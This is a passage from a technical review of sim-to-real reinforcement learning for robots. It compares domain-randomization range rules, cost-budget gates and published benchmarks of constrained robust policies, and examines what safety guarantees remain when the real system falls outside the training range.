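2. Train the policy and the critics on data from the nominal simulator. At the same time, push the critics away from accurate predictions on data from a slightly wider range, so that they disagree there.
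3. Compute the variance of the critics' predictions on the real data.
4. If the variance is above a threshold τ, widen the range, fine-tune the policy and critics, and return to step 3. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

High variance suggests that the real data are unlike anything in the range so far. If the variance never drops below the threshold τ, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping and re-examining the randomization or the data. They tested the method on simulated benchmarks and a four-legged robot.

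This ties the range to the real system without running unfinished policies on it. But the critics predict reward, and the method has no cost budget. Low variance means only that the critics' predictions are similar, which can happen even when the robot is about to fall. Danesh and colleagues also state a theorem that any difference between the real and simulated parameters changes the correct predictions by at least a proportional amount. This can't hold for every parameter. For example, if a robot's feet never slip, two different values of ground friction can give the same correct predictions.

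In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a policy trained over a wide range continues to learn on the real robot under safety constraints. The policy gradually adapts to the conditions it meets, and continual-learning techniques prevent it from forgetting what it learned in simulation. The range then matters less for performance, but the first deployed policy still depends on it.

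### Moving the ends of a range automatically

Without real data, engineers can set the range according to training progress. OpenAI's Automatic Domain Randomization (Akkaya et al.) starts with a single simulator and widens each parameter's range separately.

1. Set both ends of every range to the calibrated value.
2. In some of the episodes, pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw the other parameters from their current ranges.
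3. Run the policy and store its number of successes in a buffer for that end.
4. When the buffer holds m results, average them and empty the buffer. If the average is at least t_H, move the end outward by a fixed step Δ. If it is at most t_L, move the end inward by Δ. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. In the remaining episodes, draw every parameter from its current range. Use the records to train the policy.

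For example, let the friction range be 0.8 to 1.0, with Δ = 0.05, t_L = 10 and t_H = 20. If the policy averages 22 successes at 0.8, the range becomes 0.75 to 1.0. If it then averages 8 at 0.75, the lower end moves back to 0.8.

The team compared this rule with manually set ranges on the block task, where an episode ends after 50 successes in a row, a dropped block or a time-out. They drew the parameters for the simulated tests from manually set ranges and gave each policy ten trials on the real robot hand.

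| Training range | Training time | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set and fixed | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | not stated | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-set policy and the late automatic one, because both had the same training time and settings. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation, where the tests matched its training range, but much worse on the real hand. By the team's measure, the late automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones.

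The comparison has two weaknesses. The early, middle and late policies are snapshots from one run, so the later ones had more training as well as wider ranges. The team also hadn't retuned the hand-set ranges, which came from the older hardware. The results show that automatic widening can replace months of retuning, but careful engineers might have found equally good ranges by hand.

In a second experiment, the team tested whether the gradual growth of the ranges mattered or only their final width. They trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at four of the widths the automatic rule had reached. Policies trained with the automatic rule learned faster than all four, and the wider the fixed range, the slower the learning. Slow learning over a wide fixed range can make a feasible safety budget look infeasible.

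The rule for widening the range depends only on successes. During training, the policy received a reward of 5 for each success and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block, but drops affect the test at the ends of the range only by cutting an episode short. A policy that dropped the block in every episode after reaching 22 orientations would still pass a threshold of 20, and the range would widen.

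### The widest range for a given success rate

Automatic Domain Randomization tests one end of one parameter at a time, which takes many episodes when there are many parameters. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, treat the whole training distribution as something to optimize. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

maximize H(μ) subject to P(success) ≥ α

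over both the policy and the distribution μ. The entropy H(μ) measures how spread out the distribution is, and for a single uniform range it is the logarithm of the width. A success is an episode that passes a yes-or-no test, such as moving a box to within 3 cm of its target. The number α is the smallest acceptable share of successes.

In practice, the method alternates between two updates. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy on the current distribution μᵢ. The method then looks for the next distribution:

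maximize H(μᵢ₊₁) subject to P(success) ≥ α and KL(μᵢ₊₁ ‖ μᵢ) ≤ ε

The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, so ε limits the size of each step. The method predicts the success rate under an untried distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run. Suppose 20 of 100 episodes were on slippery floors and 8 of those succeeded, while 76 of the other 80 succeeded. A new distribution that draws slippery floors twice as often gives those episodes a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.75. The predicted success rate is (2 × 8 + 0.75 × 76) / 100 = 73 percent, down from 84. If the success rate falls below α, a backup step searches for a nearby distribution with a higher rate.

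Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the role of α, the required success rate, with a cart that has to balance on a frictionless slope of unknown angle. If the motor can push with half the force of gravity, the cart can hold its position only on slopes up to 30 degrees. If the slopes are drawn uniformly from −w to w, a policy that succeeds wherever possible has a success rate of 30/w, so α = 0.9 allows w to grow to about 33 degrees and α = 0.5 allows 60. At 60 degrees, the cart is certain to slide on half of the training slopes.

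They used α = 0.5 in all their experiments because it transferred well enough in a test on a simulated hopping robot. On six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, DORAEMON succeeded over a wider set of parameters than Automatic Domain Randomization. They then trained policies for a robot arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass, varying 17 parameters, and ran 30 trials of each method on the real arm.

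| Training method | Success in simulation, widest range | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed range at full width | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic Domain Randomization | 30% | 27% |
| Moving range aimed at a fixed reference range | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

On the real arm, DORAEMON succeeded 18 times, the method with a reference range 14 times, and Automatic Domain Randomization 8 times. DORAEMON's lead over Automatic Domain Randomization is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the reference-range method could easily be due to chance. All ten policies trained on the full range from the start failed to learn anything useful.

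The choice of α = 0.5 transfers worst to safety. Tiboni and colleagues defend using a success rate instead of an average partly because catastrophic results on impossible parameters don't distort the success rate. This is sensible for a robot that has to reach a target, since one terrible episode shouldn't stop the range from growing, but terrible episodes should count most toward a safety budget.

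### Commit, roll back or refine

If widening a range makes a policy worse, narrowing the range again doesn't repair the policy. In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) save both the policy and the range after each successful expansion and restore both after a failure. They sorted the simulator parameters for four-legged robots into seven groups: motors, mass, outside disturbances, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass, and the robot's starting state. For each group, they set a narrow baseline range and a wide outer limit. Friction starts at 0.4 to 2.0 and can reach 0.05 to 6.0. Mass starts within 10 percent of nominal and can reach 0.4 to 5 times nominal.

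In each training phase, the method proposes a wider range for one group, keeps the other groups at their last accepted ranges, and trains the policy. The new range has to pass two checks.

- In the proposed range, the average episode must last at least 85 percent of its maximum length, and the error in following speed commands must be at most 0.5.
- In the last accepted range, the error may be at most 5 percent higher than that of the saved policy, and the reward at most 5 percent lower.

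If both gates pass, the method saves the new policy and range. If either fails, it restores the saved policy and tries a limit 40 percent of the way from the accepted limit to the failed one. For example, if the accepted mass limit is 2 times nominal and 3 times nominal fails, the method next tries 2.4 times nominal. After repeated failures, it marks a boundary and moves on to another group.

Bai and colleagues examined 1,509 phases from 65 training runs to see whether the second gate, which checks for worse performance in the old range, adds anything. When both gates passed, the range grew further over the next three decisions in 85.8 percent of cases. When the policy did well enough in the new range but had got worse in the old one, the range grew further in 55.6 percent of cases, even though episodes in the new range lasted slightly longer on average.

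They then tested the policies under conditions well beyond normal operation. An episode counted as a success if it lasted at least 95 percent of its maximum length with a speed error of at most 0.4. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. Active Domain Randomization is different from OpenAI's similarly named method. Raparthy and colleagues explain that it trains a second policy to choose simulators in which the robot behaves most differently from how it does in a reference simulator.

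| Training method | Motors | Disturbances | Ground contact | All seven groups at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups widened | 69.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 36.8% |
| HORIZON, all seven groups widened | 63.4% | 62.9% | 98.5% | 28.1% |
| Active Domain Randomization | 50.0% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 14.7% |

Widening the ranges for only motors, mass, disturbances and centre of mass gave the best result when all seven parameter groups shifted together. Randomizing the extra groups seems to have taken training time from the harder ones. This supports the view that the choice of range matters, and counts against the assumption that more randomization is always safer. But the best policy failed in 63 percent of the hardest episodes, and the results include no constraint cost for any of them.

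Bai and colleagues modified a real Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, by locking its knees, lengthening its legs by 15 cm and attaching iron balls of 3 or 5 kg. A policy trained on the narrow baseline ranges couldn't walk forward on the longer legs and fell when the front knees were locked. The HORIZON policy coped with these changes, but Bai and colleagues describe the outcomes in words and don't count falls, so the trials can't support a claim about a cost budget.

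A policy can also pass the length gate despite falls. If a fall ends an episode, and falls happen halfway through on average, a policy that falls in 30 percent of episodes can still have an average episode length of 85 percent of the maximum.

### A cost budget as the gate

These rules accept different ranges when they use a budget instead of task success. The table assumes that the policy from the three-floor example usually reaches its goal, even on the slippery floor, where it often touches the ground on the way.

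| Floor | Episodes that reach the goal | Expected cost | Success gate, at least 50% | Cost gate, at most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grippy | 98% | 5 | accept | accept |
| Normal | 95% | 10 | accept | accept |
| Slippery | 80% | 45 | accept | reject |

One rule is to widen the range only while the cost at its boundary is within the budget d. Under this rule, training starts on the normal floor, adds the grippy floor, and stops before the slippery one. The budget then holds at every value in the range.

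The rule can then get stuck. The average cost over the two accepted floors is 7.5, far below the budget, so the multiplier λ falls and the policy can make more contacts to gain speed. Its cost on the slippery floor is then likely to rise above 45, which puts that floor further from being accepted and makes the range harder to widen.

A trial phase like HORIZON's could help, because the policy would train on the slippery floor before the gate is applied. But a single multiplier would still respond only to the average cost of 20, so the slippery floor needs its own multiplier during the trial, as under the worst-case constraint. If the cost on that floor drops to 22, the range can grow, and if it stays at 45, the method rolls back. Choosing the range well therefore doesn't remove the need to choose the constraint.

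DORAEMON could use a budget without any change to its mathematics by counting an episode as a success when its cost is at most 25. Suppose every episode succeeds on the grippy and normal floors, but only one in ten succeeds on the slippery floor. If the slippery floor makes up a share p of the draws, the success rate is 1 − 0.9p. With a required success rate of α = 0.5, the three floors can have equal shares. With α = 0.9, the slippery floor can have a share of at most 11 percent. Neither setting makes the robot safer on that floor, because α limits only how often the floor is used in training.

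A cost gate needs a performance gate too, because a wheeled robot that stands still would pass the cost gate on every floor.

Sampling error is also more dangerous here, because the rule keeps testing the same boundary. If half of 4,096 simulators test the 14 ends of seven parameter ranges, each end gets about 146 episodes per round. With a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is about 3.3. An end with a true cost of 30 appears to be within a budget of 25 in about 6.5 percent of rounds. Over 20 rounds, it has about a three in four chance of passing at least once. Setting the gate at 20 instead of 25 reduces that chance to about 2.5 percent. A rule that can also move an end inward will correct some of these errors, provided it keeps testing until training stops.

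Testing the ends of each parameter's range one at a time can also miss combinations that exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and, at the lowest friction, the cost is 45 for the heaviest quarter of loads and 15 for the others. The average over loads is 22.5, so the lowest friction passes. The accepted range then includes low friction with a heavy load, which exceeds the budget by 20.

### Curricula with a budget

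Training that moves gradually from easy conditions to hard ones is called a curriculum, and few published curricula include a cost budget. The closest to the rule above is Safe Curriculum Generation, which Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It starts from a target distribution, which describes the tasks the policy should finally master. At each stage, it chooses the distribution closest to the target in which every task meets two conditions:

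predicted reward ≥ ζ and predicted cost ≤ D̃

A further limit prevents the new distribution from moving too far from tasks the policy already handles. Early in training, there may be no task that meets both conditions, so the method prioritizes tasks with low cost first and then tasks with high reward. The threshold D̃ applies to each task separately, while the policy trains under an ordinary average budget.

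The method was tested on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of zero, in which the robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. An existing curriculum that considered only reward placed early goals inside or behind the hazards, because those goals were close to the start. In the maze, its final policies avoided the hazards, but only after many violations during training. A version that checked only cost learned policies that weren't good enough at the task, the same problem as with a robot that stands still. The method with both conditions was the only one to combine zero cost with the highest median success rate in all three tasks. It has no formal guarantee, and if the starting tasks are unsafe, it may take many iterations to find safe ones.

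The experiments differ from domain randomization because the tasks varied in goal position and required precision, not in friction or mass, and the policy could observe which task it had. Floor friction that the policy cannot observe is harder to handle, since identifying it can itself incur cost.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) changes the budget instead of the tasks, starting with a loose budget and tightening it as the agent improves. A strict budget at the start leaves the agent with hardly any successful episodes to learn from. Engineers could do the same each time they widen a physical range, briefly loosening the budget on a new floor before judging the policy there.

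Neither method widens a physical range while keeping the cost at its edge within a budget, and neither do Automatic Domain Randomization, DORAEMON or HORIZON. Very few published methods, if any, appear to do so. The case for cost-gated widening therefore rests on reasoning and on results for task success.

### A range shaped by the policy's ability

The main objection to all of these rules is that they stop widening the range where the policy fails. The resulting range reflects what the policy can do rather than the engineers' uncertainty about the real system. In the three-floor example, the cost gate drops the slippery floor from training even though that floor is still in the building. An engineer could then truthfully report that the budget holds at every value in the range, with a highest cost of 10. If the range had been set from measurements, the same policy would have failed the check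 at a cost of 45, and someone would have had to address the failure.

The end points also depend on chance during training. Tiboni and colleagues found that the width reached by Automatic Domain Randomization varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. Two teams with the same robot and the same budget could therefore make different safety claims because their seeds differed.

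A range can also expand to include conditions that are irrelevant to the real robot. Raparthy and colleagues train a sampler to find conditions just beyond the policy's current ability, and warn that such methods can propose impossible environments with unrealistic physical parameters. HORIZON's limit of 5 times the nominal mass may help a policy learn to recover from trouble, but few four-legged robots will ever reach that mass.

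Akkaya and colleagues answer that a good enough policy will expand its ranges far beyond anything an engineer would set by hand. If the final range contains every plausible value, it doesn't matter that the policy's ability determined where it stopped. Their results on the robot hand support this for task success. However, a cost gate is usually stricter than a gate on task success, and the more often it stops a range early, the less likely the final range is to contain every plausible value.

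A better solution is to separate the target range from the range used at each stage of training. Engineers set the target range from measurements or recorded data, and the automatic rule decides only the order in which training covers it. The cart-pole controller is the simplest example. Its ranges grew from zero to 10 percent on a fixed schedule over 500 episodes. With the full 10 percent from the start, the controller failed to swing the pole up within 7 seconds. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar schedule towards a preset range but starts it only once the policy's success rate is high enough. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to keep training on earlier cases as harder ones are added, and to check at the end that the training distribution covers the intended conditions.

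When the target range is set separately, it is useful to know where the range stops growing. If measured friction goes down to 0.4 and the cost gate stops at 0.55, the engineers know the policy hasn't mastered floors with friction between those values, and they can train longer before deciding whether to rule those floors out.

Changing the parameter range cannot correct an error that every simulator shares. For their three-state example, As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeds the cost budget in the real environment under any training distribution, even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality.

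## What stricter constraints gain and cost in simulated tests

Researchers can compare constraints without a robot by training policies in one set of simulators and testing them in others, whose altered parameters stand in for the real system. Three papers, from 2020, 2023 and 2025, report both safety and reward from such tests. Altered simulators can't reproduce every difference between simulation and reality, but they make it easy to test many policies at many parameter values.

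### Worst-case training in 2020

Mankowitz and colleagues used the Real-World RL suite, which adds safety constraints and adjustable physics to standard simulated control tasks. They first tested, on ten tasks, whether policies that met a cost budget in the nominal simulator would still meet it when the physics changed. As the changes grew, the policies' cost rose above the limit and their reward fell.

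The main comparison used six tasks: three versions of a cart that swings up a pole, two of a two-legged walker and one of a four-legged robot. Each task had one uncertain parameter, such as the pole's mass or the length of the walker's thigh. The worst-case methods trained against three values of that parameter, such as pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The tests used nine or ten other values, such as pole masses from 0.05 to 0.8.

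An episode lasts 1,000 steps and can earn a reward of at most 1,000. The limit on the average cost per step was 0.1 or 0.115 on five tasks and 0.7 on the four-legged one. The overshoot in the table is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Each figure is an average over all the tests and five training runs, and the columns give results for two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

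| What training treats as worst-case | Reward, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (budget in the nominal simulator only) | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Reward and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training policies for the worst-case cost reduced their overshoot of the cost budget by almost 40 percent without lowering their reward in the altered simulators, while training for the worst-case reward barely improved safety. The rewards have a spread of 57 to 93 points either way, so the gains with D4PG could be due to chance, but the 154-point gain with DMPO is less likely to be.

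The better policies were still far from safe, since an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the whole limit on five of the six tasks. One reason is that a worst-case constraint doesn't cover values outside the training range, and 39 of the 55 test values lie outside it. For the walker's torso, training covered lengths from 0.30 to 0.34, and the tests started at 0.42.

On the task with an uncertain thigh length, where the test values were close to the training values, the worst-case policies kept their cost well below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too conservative there. On other tasks, it was not conservative enough.

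The experiment also can't show whether a worst-case constraint is better than an average one, because no method constrained the average cost over the three training values. The policies that the worst-case constraint outperformed had a budget only in the nominal simulator.

### The 2023 benchmark

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced RAMU, has a comparison that comes closer to answering this question. It uses five tasks from the same suite. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 100 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy may be unsafe in up to a tenth of its steps.

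| Tasks | What counts as unsafe | Parameter varied in tests | Nominal value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | cart outside its allowed stretch of track | pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walking and running | a joint moving too fast | torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged walking and running | a joint bent too far | torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

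All the methods used the same constrained learning algorithm, with one million training steps and five training runs per task. Queeney and Benosman then tested every policy at values across the range, for ten episodes at each value.

The experiments included two versions of domain randomization. One varied the same parameter in training as in the tests, but only over the middle half of the test range, for example pole lengths from 0.875 to 1.125. The other varied a different parameter in training, such as the mass of the pole. Another method used an adversary, a second policy that tries to raise the cost and takes over the robot's actions 5 percent of the time during training. The next table shows reward and cost relative to the policy trained with a budget in the nominal simulator only.

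| Training method | Tests within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator only | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with extra weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

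When it varied the right parameter, domain randomization with an average constraint earned the highest reward of any method and met the cost budget in 76 percent of the tests. RAMU's stricter version met the budget in 4 percentage points more of the tests but earned about 5 percent less reward. The adversary met it in 6 percentage points more and earned about 8 percent less.

Those differences are small for the amount of data. Each method produced 25 policies, so if every task had the same number of test values, each policy accounts for 4 percent of a method's tests. The difference in cost is clearer. Relative cost was 29 percent lower with the stricter RAMU than with domain randomization, and 33 percent lower with the adversary. Stricter training mostly moved policies further below the budget and only sometimes turned a failure into a pass.

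The table also supports the view that the choice of range matters most. Varying the wrong parameter instead of the right one reduced the share of passed tests by 21 points, while switching RAMU from a plain average to its risk-averse version raised the share by only 6. RAMU's advantage is that it can be used without knowing which parameter the tests will change.

Half of the test range lay outside the training range, and the failures may have been concentrated there. The 24 percent failure rate therefore doesn't show that the average constraint failed within the training range.

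The adversary kept the four-legged robot safe more reliably than RAMU did, but RAMU was safer on the other three tasks. The adversary's policies earned noticeably less reward on the two running tasks, which suggests that their caution reduces reward most when the goal is speed.

The benchmark's design probably makes the reward lost to safety constraints look small. Researchers can adjust how strictly the suite defines an unsafe step. Queeney and Benosman chose the strictest of four settings at which the constrained algorithm still earned as much reward as an unconstrained one, or came closest to it on the two running tasks. They reasonably wanted tasks that were difficult but solvable. But because they selected settings with little conflict between safety and reward, the benchmark can't show how much reward is lost under a strict constraint when the conflict is large, as it is for a delivery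 robot that has to choose between moving fast and not slipping.

### SPiDR on six tasks

As and colleagues compared SPiDR, which adds cost where randomized simulators disagree, with RAMU, plain domain randomization and training in the nominal simulator. Four of their six tasks came from the Real-World RL suite. In the fifth, a simple robot had to reach goals without hitting vases or entering hazardous zones, and in the sixth, a race car had to avoid obstacles. They trained five policies for each method on each task.

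Most of these tests changed some parameters that training had kept fixed. On the cart-pole task, for example, training varied motor strength but not pole length, and the tests changed the length by up to 0.25 in either direction. On the four-legged running task, training kept ground friction at its nominal value, and the tests lowered it by up to 0.95. The gap between training and testing was largest for the race car. Its training simulator ignored the forces between tyre and ground, while the test simulator included them along with detailed motor dynamics, so no parameter setting in training could reproduce the test car.

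Policies trained with plain domain randomization or in the nominal simulator exceeded the cost budget on all six tasks, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the suite, but SPiDR did much better on the race car, where no other method stayed within the budget.

As and colleagues judged how much reward was lost by comparing each policy with the best performance achievable on the test system itself. They describe SPiDR's reward as competitive with that optimum on the humanoid, four-legged, two-legged and race car tasks, but don't say the same of the cart-pole and navigation tasks. Being competitive is a good result, because a policy that trains directly on the test system has no uncertainty to allow for.

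Domain randomization failed on every task here but passed 76 percent of the tests in 2023, probably because the parameters were chosen differently. Queeney and Benosman trained it on the parameter that they later tested, while As and colleagues mostly added test parameters that training had never varied. The tests by As and colleagues are closer to the 2023 version that randomized the wrong parameter, which passed only 55 percent. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that SPiDR helps when engineers leave out a parameter that matters, but weaker evidence that it helps when they randomize the right ones.

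The two papers also measure success differently. Queeney and Benosman count how many test values a policy passes. As and colleagues report the expected cost on the test environments. In the navigation task, they drew the test parameters at random, so the result is an average over the test range. A policy could meet the budget on average and still exceed it at some values, as the walking policy did on the slippery floor.

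As and colleagues also checked whether the added penalty was large enough. For each task, they compared the average penalty with the difference in a policy's cost between the training and test simulators. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, but only barely on the humanoid task. The narrow margin helps to explain why SPiDR lost so little reward there, though a slightly larger mismatch could have eliminated that margin.

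SPiDR still met the budget on the cart-pole task when the policy received only small greyscale images. The extra simulation lengthened training by about a tenth, from 30 minutes to about 33.

### The penalty weight and the size of the ensemble

For the pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found the weight of 0.6 by testing nine weights from 0 to 0.95. They repeated this sweep for several ranges of motor strength, and the amount of reward the policies lost at 0.6 depended on how wide the range was.

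A second sweep on the same task used a different learning algorithm, PPO, and a solver that penalizes the policy once its running cost exceeds the budget. The solver aims to keep individual episodes within the budget with high probability, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost. Without a disagreement penalty, the policies still exceeded the budget. A penalty weight of 1 brought them within it with a small loss of reward. The other weights in the sweep were 0.001 and 0.01, so the results don't show where between 0.01 and 1 the policies become safe.

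As and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 128 simulators, doubling it each time, on the two-legged, four-legged and humanoid tasks. With 8 or more simulators, the cost stayed within the budget on all three tasks. Larger ensembles hardly changed the reward, and using up to 32 simulators made training only slightly longer.

Part of the reason why small ensembles are less safe may be arithmetic. SPiDR's penalty uses the average squared distance of the predictions from their own mean. With n random predictions, this understates the true variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average:

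| Ensemble size | Share of the true variance, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 87.5% |
| 32 | 97% |

With an ensemble of one, the disagreement penalty is always zero, so the method reduces to ordinary domain randomization. With an ensemble of two, the penalty is on average half its intended size. Doubling the weight would correct the average, but the estimates would still be noisy from step to step. The threshold of 8 members therefore probably depends on the weight, and 8 may not be enough at a different weight.

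### The performance cost of a wide range

Like stricter constraints, wider randomization ranges can reduce reward, with any constraint or none. They slowed learning in the robot-hand experiments and made training fail in the box-pushing experiments.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, likewise warn that training can become unstable when the simulated variation is too aggressive. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable for a policy that can't tell which simulator it is in. Suppose a gentle push earns 10 more reward than a hard push if the motor is strong, and a hard push earns 10 more than a gentle one if the motor is weak. A policy that pushes gently with probability q loses 10 × (1 − q) on average with the strong motor and 10 × q with the weak one. At least one of these losses is 5 or more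 for any q. More training data doesn't help, because the policy can't choose differently in the two cases.

The same reasoning applies to safety cost, as with the robot that has to brake before a ledge. A wider range of simulator parameters tends to include more of these conflicts.

Han and Feng use a network to compress recent transitions into a short description of the environment, which the policy receives as an extra input. Other networks predict the whole distribution of future cost, not only its average, so the policy can act more cautiously while the description is uncertain and less cautiously as it improves. Most of the caution therefore comes early in a deployment.

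The theory behind RAMU and SPiDR concerns policies that act on the current state alone, and Mankowitz and colleagues define their policies the same way. Policies with memory could lose less reward under strict constraints than the benchmarks show.

Queeney and Benosman trained RAMU on the two running tasks with average perturbations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. With larger perturbations, the policies stayed within the cost budget more reliably but earned less reward. The researchers chose 10 percent because it improved safety without a meaningful loss of reward.

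However, a wider randomization range doesn't always reduce reward. In their main comparison, domain randomization over the right parameter earned 14 percent more than training in the nominal simulator alone, averaged over the altered tests. Moderate variation can lose less reward in the nominal simulator than it gains elsewhere. The loss becomes serious when the range includes conditions that require incompatible behaviour, or that the policy can't master in the available training time.

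### Ranges, tuning and the missing comparison

In all three papers, the researchers who proposed the method also chose the test ranges. Mankowitz and colleagues say that both training and test values are commonly chosen by hand, using knowledge of the system. The ranges vary widely. In As and colleagues' navigation task, the tests increased the robot's mass by at most 5 percent. In the 2020 tests, the four-legged robot's shins were 3.4 to 4.8 times their nominal length.

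The range of parameters tested can change a result as much as the method does. For example, a policy that meets its cost budget only for pole lengths between 0.9 and 1.1 would pass all tests in that range, 40 percent of evenly spaced tests between 0.75 and 1.25, and 20 percent between 0.5 and 1.5. The share of tests passed is useful for ranking methods, but it isn't a probability of safe deployment because it doesn't account for how likely each length is on a real machine.

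It is also hard to tell whether the competing methods were tuned equally. On the two running tasks, Queeney and Benosman's sweep for RAMU used the same altered simulators as the final tests, so its setting was chosen with knowledge of the test conditions. SPiDR's recommended procedure for choosing the weight ends with trials on the target system, which in a benchmark is the test simulator. Plain domain randomization has no comparable setting in these experiments. Engineers could give it one by lowering the cost budget used in training or widening the range of simulator parameters, but As and colleagues examined those options only on the race car. A method whose margin is tuned until it passes will naturally look safer than a method without a margin.

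Because RAMU trained in a single simulator, SPiDR's advantage on the race car could come partly from the randomization and partly from the penalty. A version of RAMU trained in randomized simulators would help separate the two effects.

The largest omission from the comparison is a worst-case method, which would constrain the highest cost over the range. As and colleagues don't include one among their baselines, although they name the work of Mankowitz and colleagues as one of the first practical methods of this kind for continuous control. The comparison therefore can't show whether SPiDR earns more reward than a worst-case constraint, or whether it is equally safe. The adversary in the 2023 benchmark doesn't substitute for a worst-case method, because it interferes with the robot's actions and leaves friction, mass and length at their nominal values.

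A more direct experiment would train three policies on the same parameter range, with the same learning algorithm and amount of tuning. One would use a single multiplier for the average cost, one a separate multiplier for each of, say, 16 parameter settings, and one a disagreement penalty. Researchers could then compare the policies' rewards and highest costs at settings not used in training, both inside and outside the range. None of the three papers reports such a test.

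## What happens when the real system falls outside the range

The altered test systems in these benchmarks are still simulators, and the researchers know exactly how they differ from the training simulators. A real robot can differ in ways nobody anticipated. The policy then stays within budget only if the extra cost fits into the part of the budget left unused after training, which tends to be very small. Where a faster gait earns more reward and incurs more cost, the multiplier λ falls until the policy uses almost the whole budget in simulation. If the simulated cost is 24 and the budget is 25, an extra cost of 2 on the real robot violates the constraint.

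### A value beyond the range

Suppose training varies floor friction from 0.4 to 1.5, as it did for the Bolt robot. A foot holds as long as its sideways push, divided by the load on it, stays below the friction coefficient. A policy that gains speed by pushing harder may well reach a ratio of 0.38, which is not penalized on any training floor. Its feet hold on all of them, so friction doesn't affect the cost. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.35, the feet slip at every hard push.

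The safety cost can stay flat across the whole range and rise steeply just past its end. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* says randomization should help when the real system lies within or near the trained variations. How near it has to be depends on where the cost starts to rise, which tests inside the range can't reveal if the rise begins outside it.

### A parameter that training never varied

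A parameter with a fixed value in training has a range of zero width, so almost any real value lies outside it. Sometimes varying another parameter covers the difference. For example, a cart's acceleration is the motor's force divided by the cart's mass. Suppose training varies motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal but never varies mass. A real cart that is 10 percent heavier than the simulated one accelerates like the simulated cart with a motor strength of 0.91, which is within the training range. If the real cart is 50 percent heavier, the equivalent motor strength is 0.67, which is below the range.

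Even the mild case is only a partial match. A bump moves the heavier cart less than the nominal cart, but weakening the nominal cart's motor doesn't change how far a bump moves it. No single motor strength can therefore match the heavier cart's response to both the motor and the bump.

### Unmodelled dynamics

In the third case, no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real behaviour. As and colleagues trained their simulated race car with a simplified bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The model leaves out tyre forces, so the simulated car follows its steering angle at any speed.

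A real car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R to take a bend of radius R at speed v, and its tyres can supply at most about their friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a bend of radius 0.5 metres, the limit is about 2 metres a second. Above that speed the car slides outwards, whatever the steering angle. Changing the throttle or mass in the simplified model never produces this slide.

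### What is left of each guarantee

The table lists what remains of each guarantee in the three cases.

| Method | Value beyond the range | Parameter never varied | Unmodelled dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or tail-risk constraint | nothing | nothing, unless a varied parameter has the same effect | nothing |
| Worst case over parameter values | nothing past the end point | nothing, unless a varied parameter has the same effect | nothing |
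| Worst case over a set of dynamics | holds if the set contains the real dynamics | holds if the set contains the real dynamics | holds if the set contains the real dynamics |
| Penalty at least as large as the true distance to the real system | holds | holds | holds |
| Penalty based on simulator disagreement | holds only close to the training simulators | can miss the parameter | can miss the effect |
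| Better choice of range | widening the range can repair it | adding the parameter can repair it | no range repairs it |

Russel and colleagues used sets of transition probabilities that don't refer to simulator parameters, so the sets can cover both a wrong friction value and a missing tyre model. But engineers can't confirm in simulation that the real dynamics lie inside such a set.

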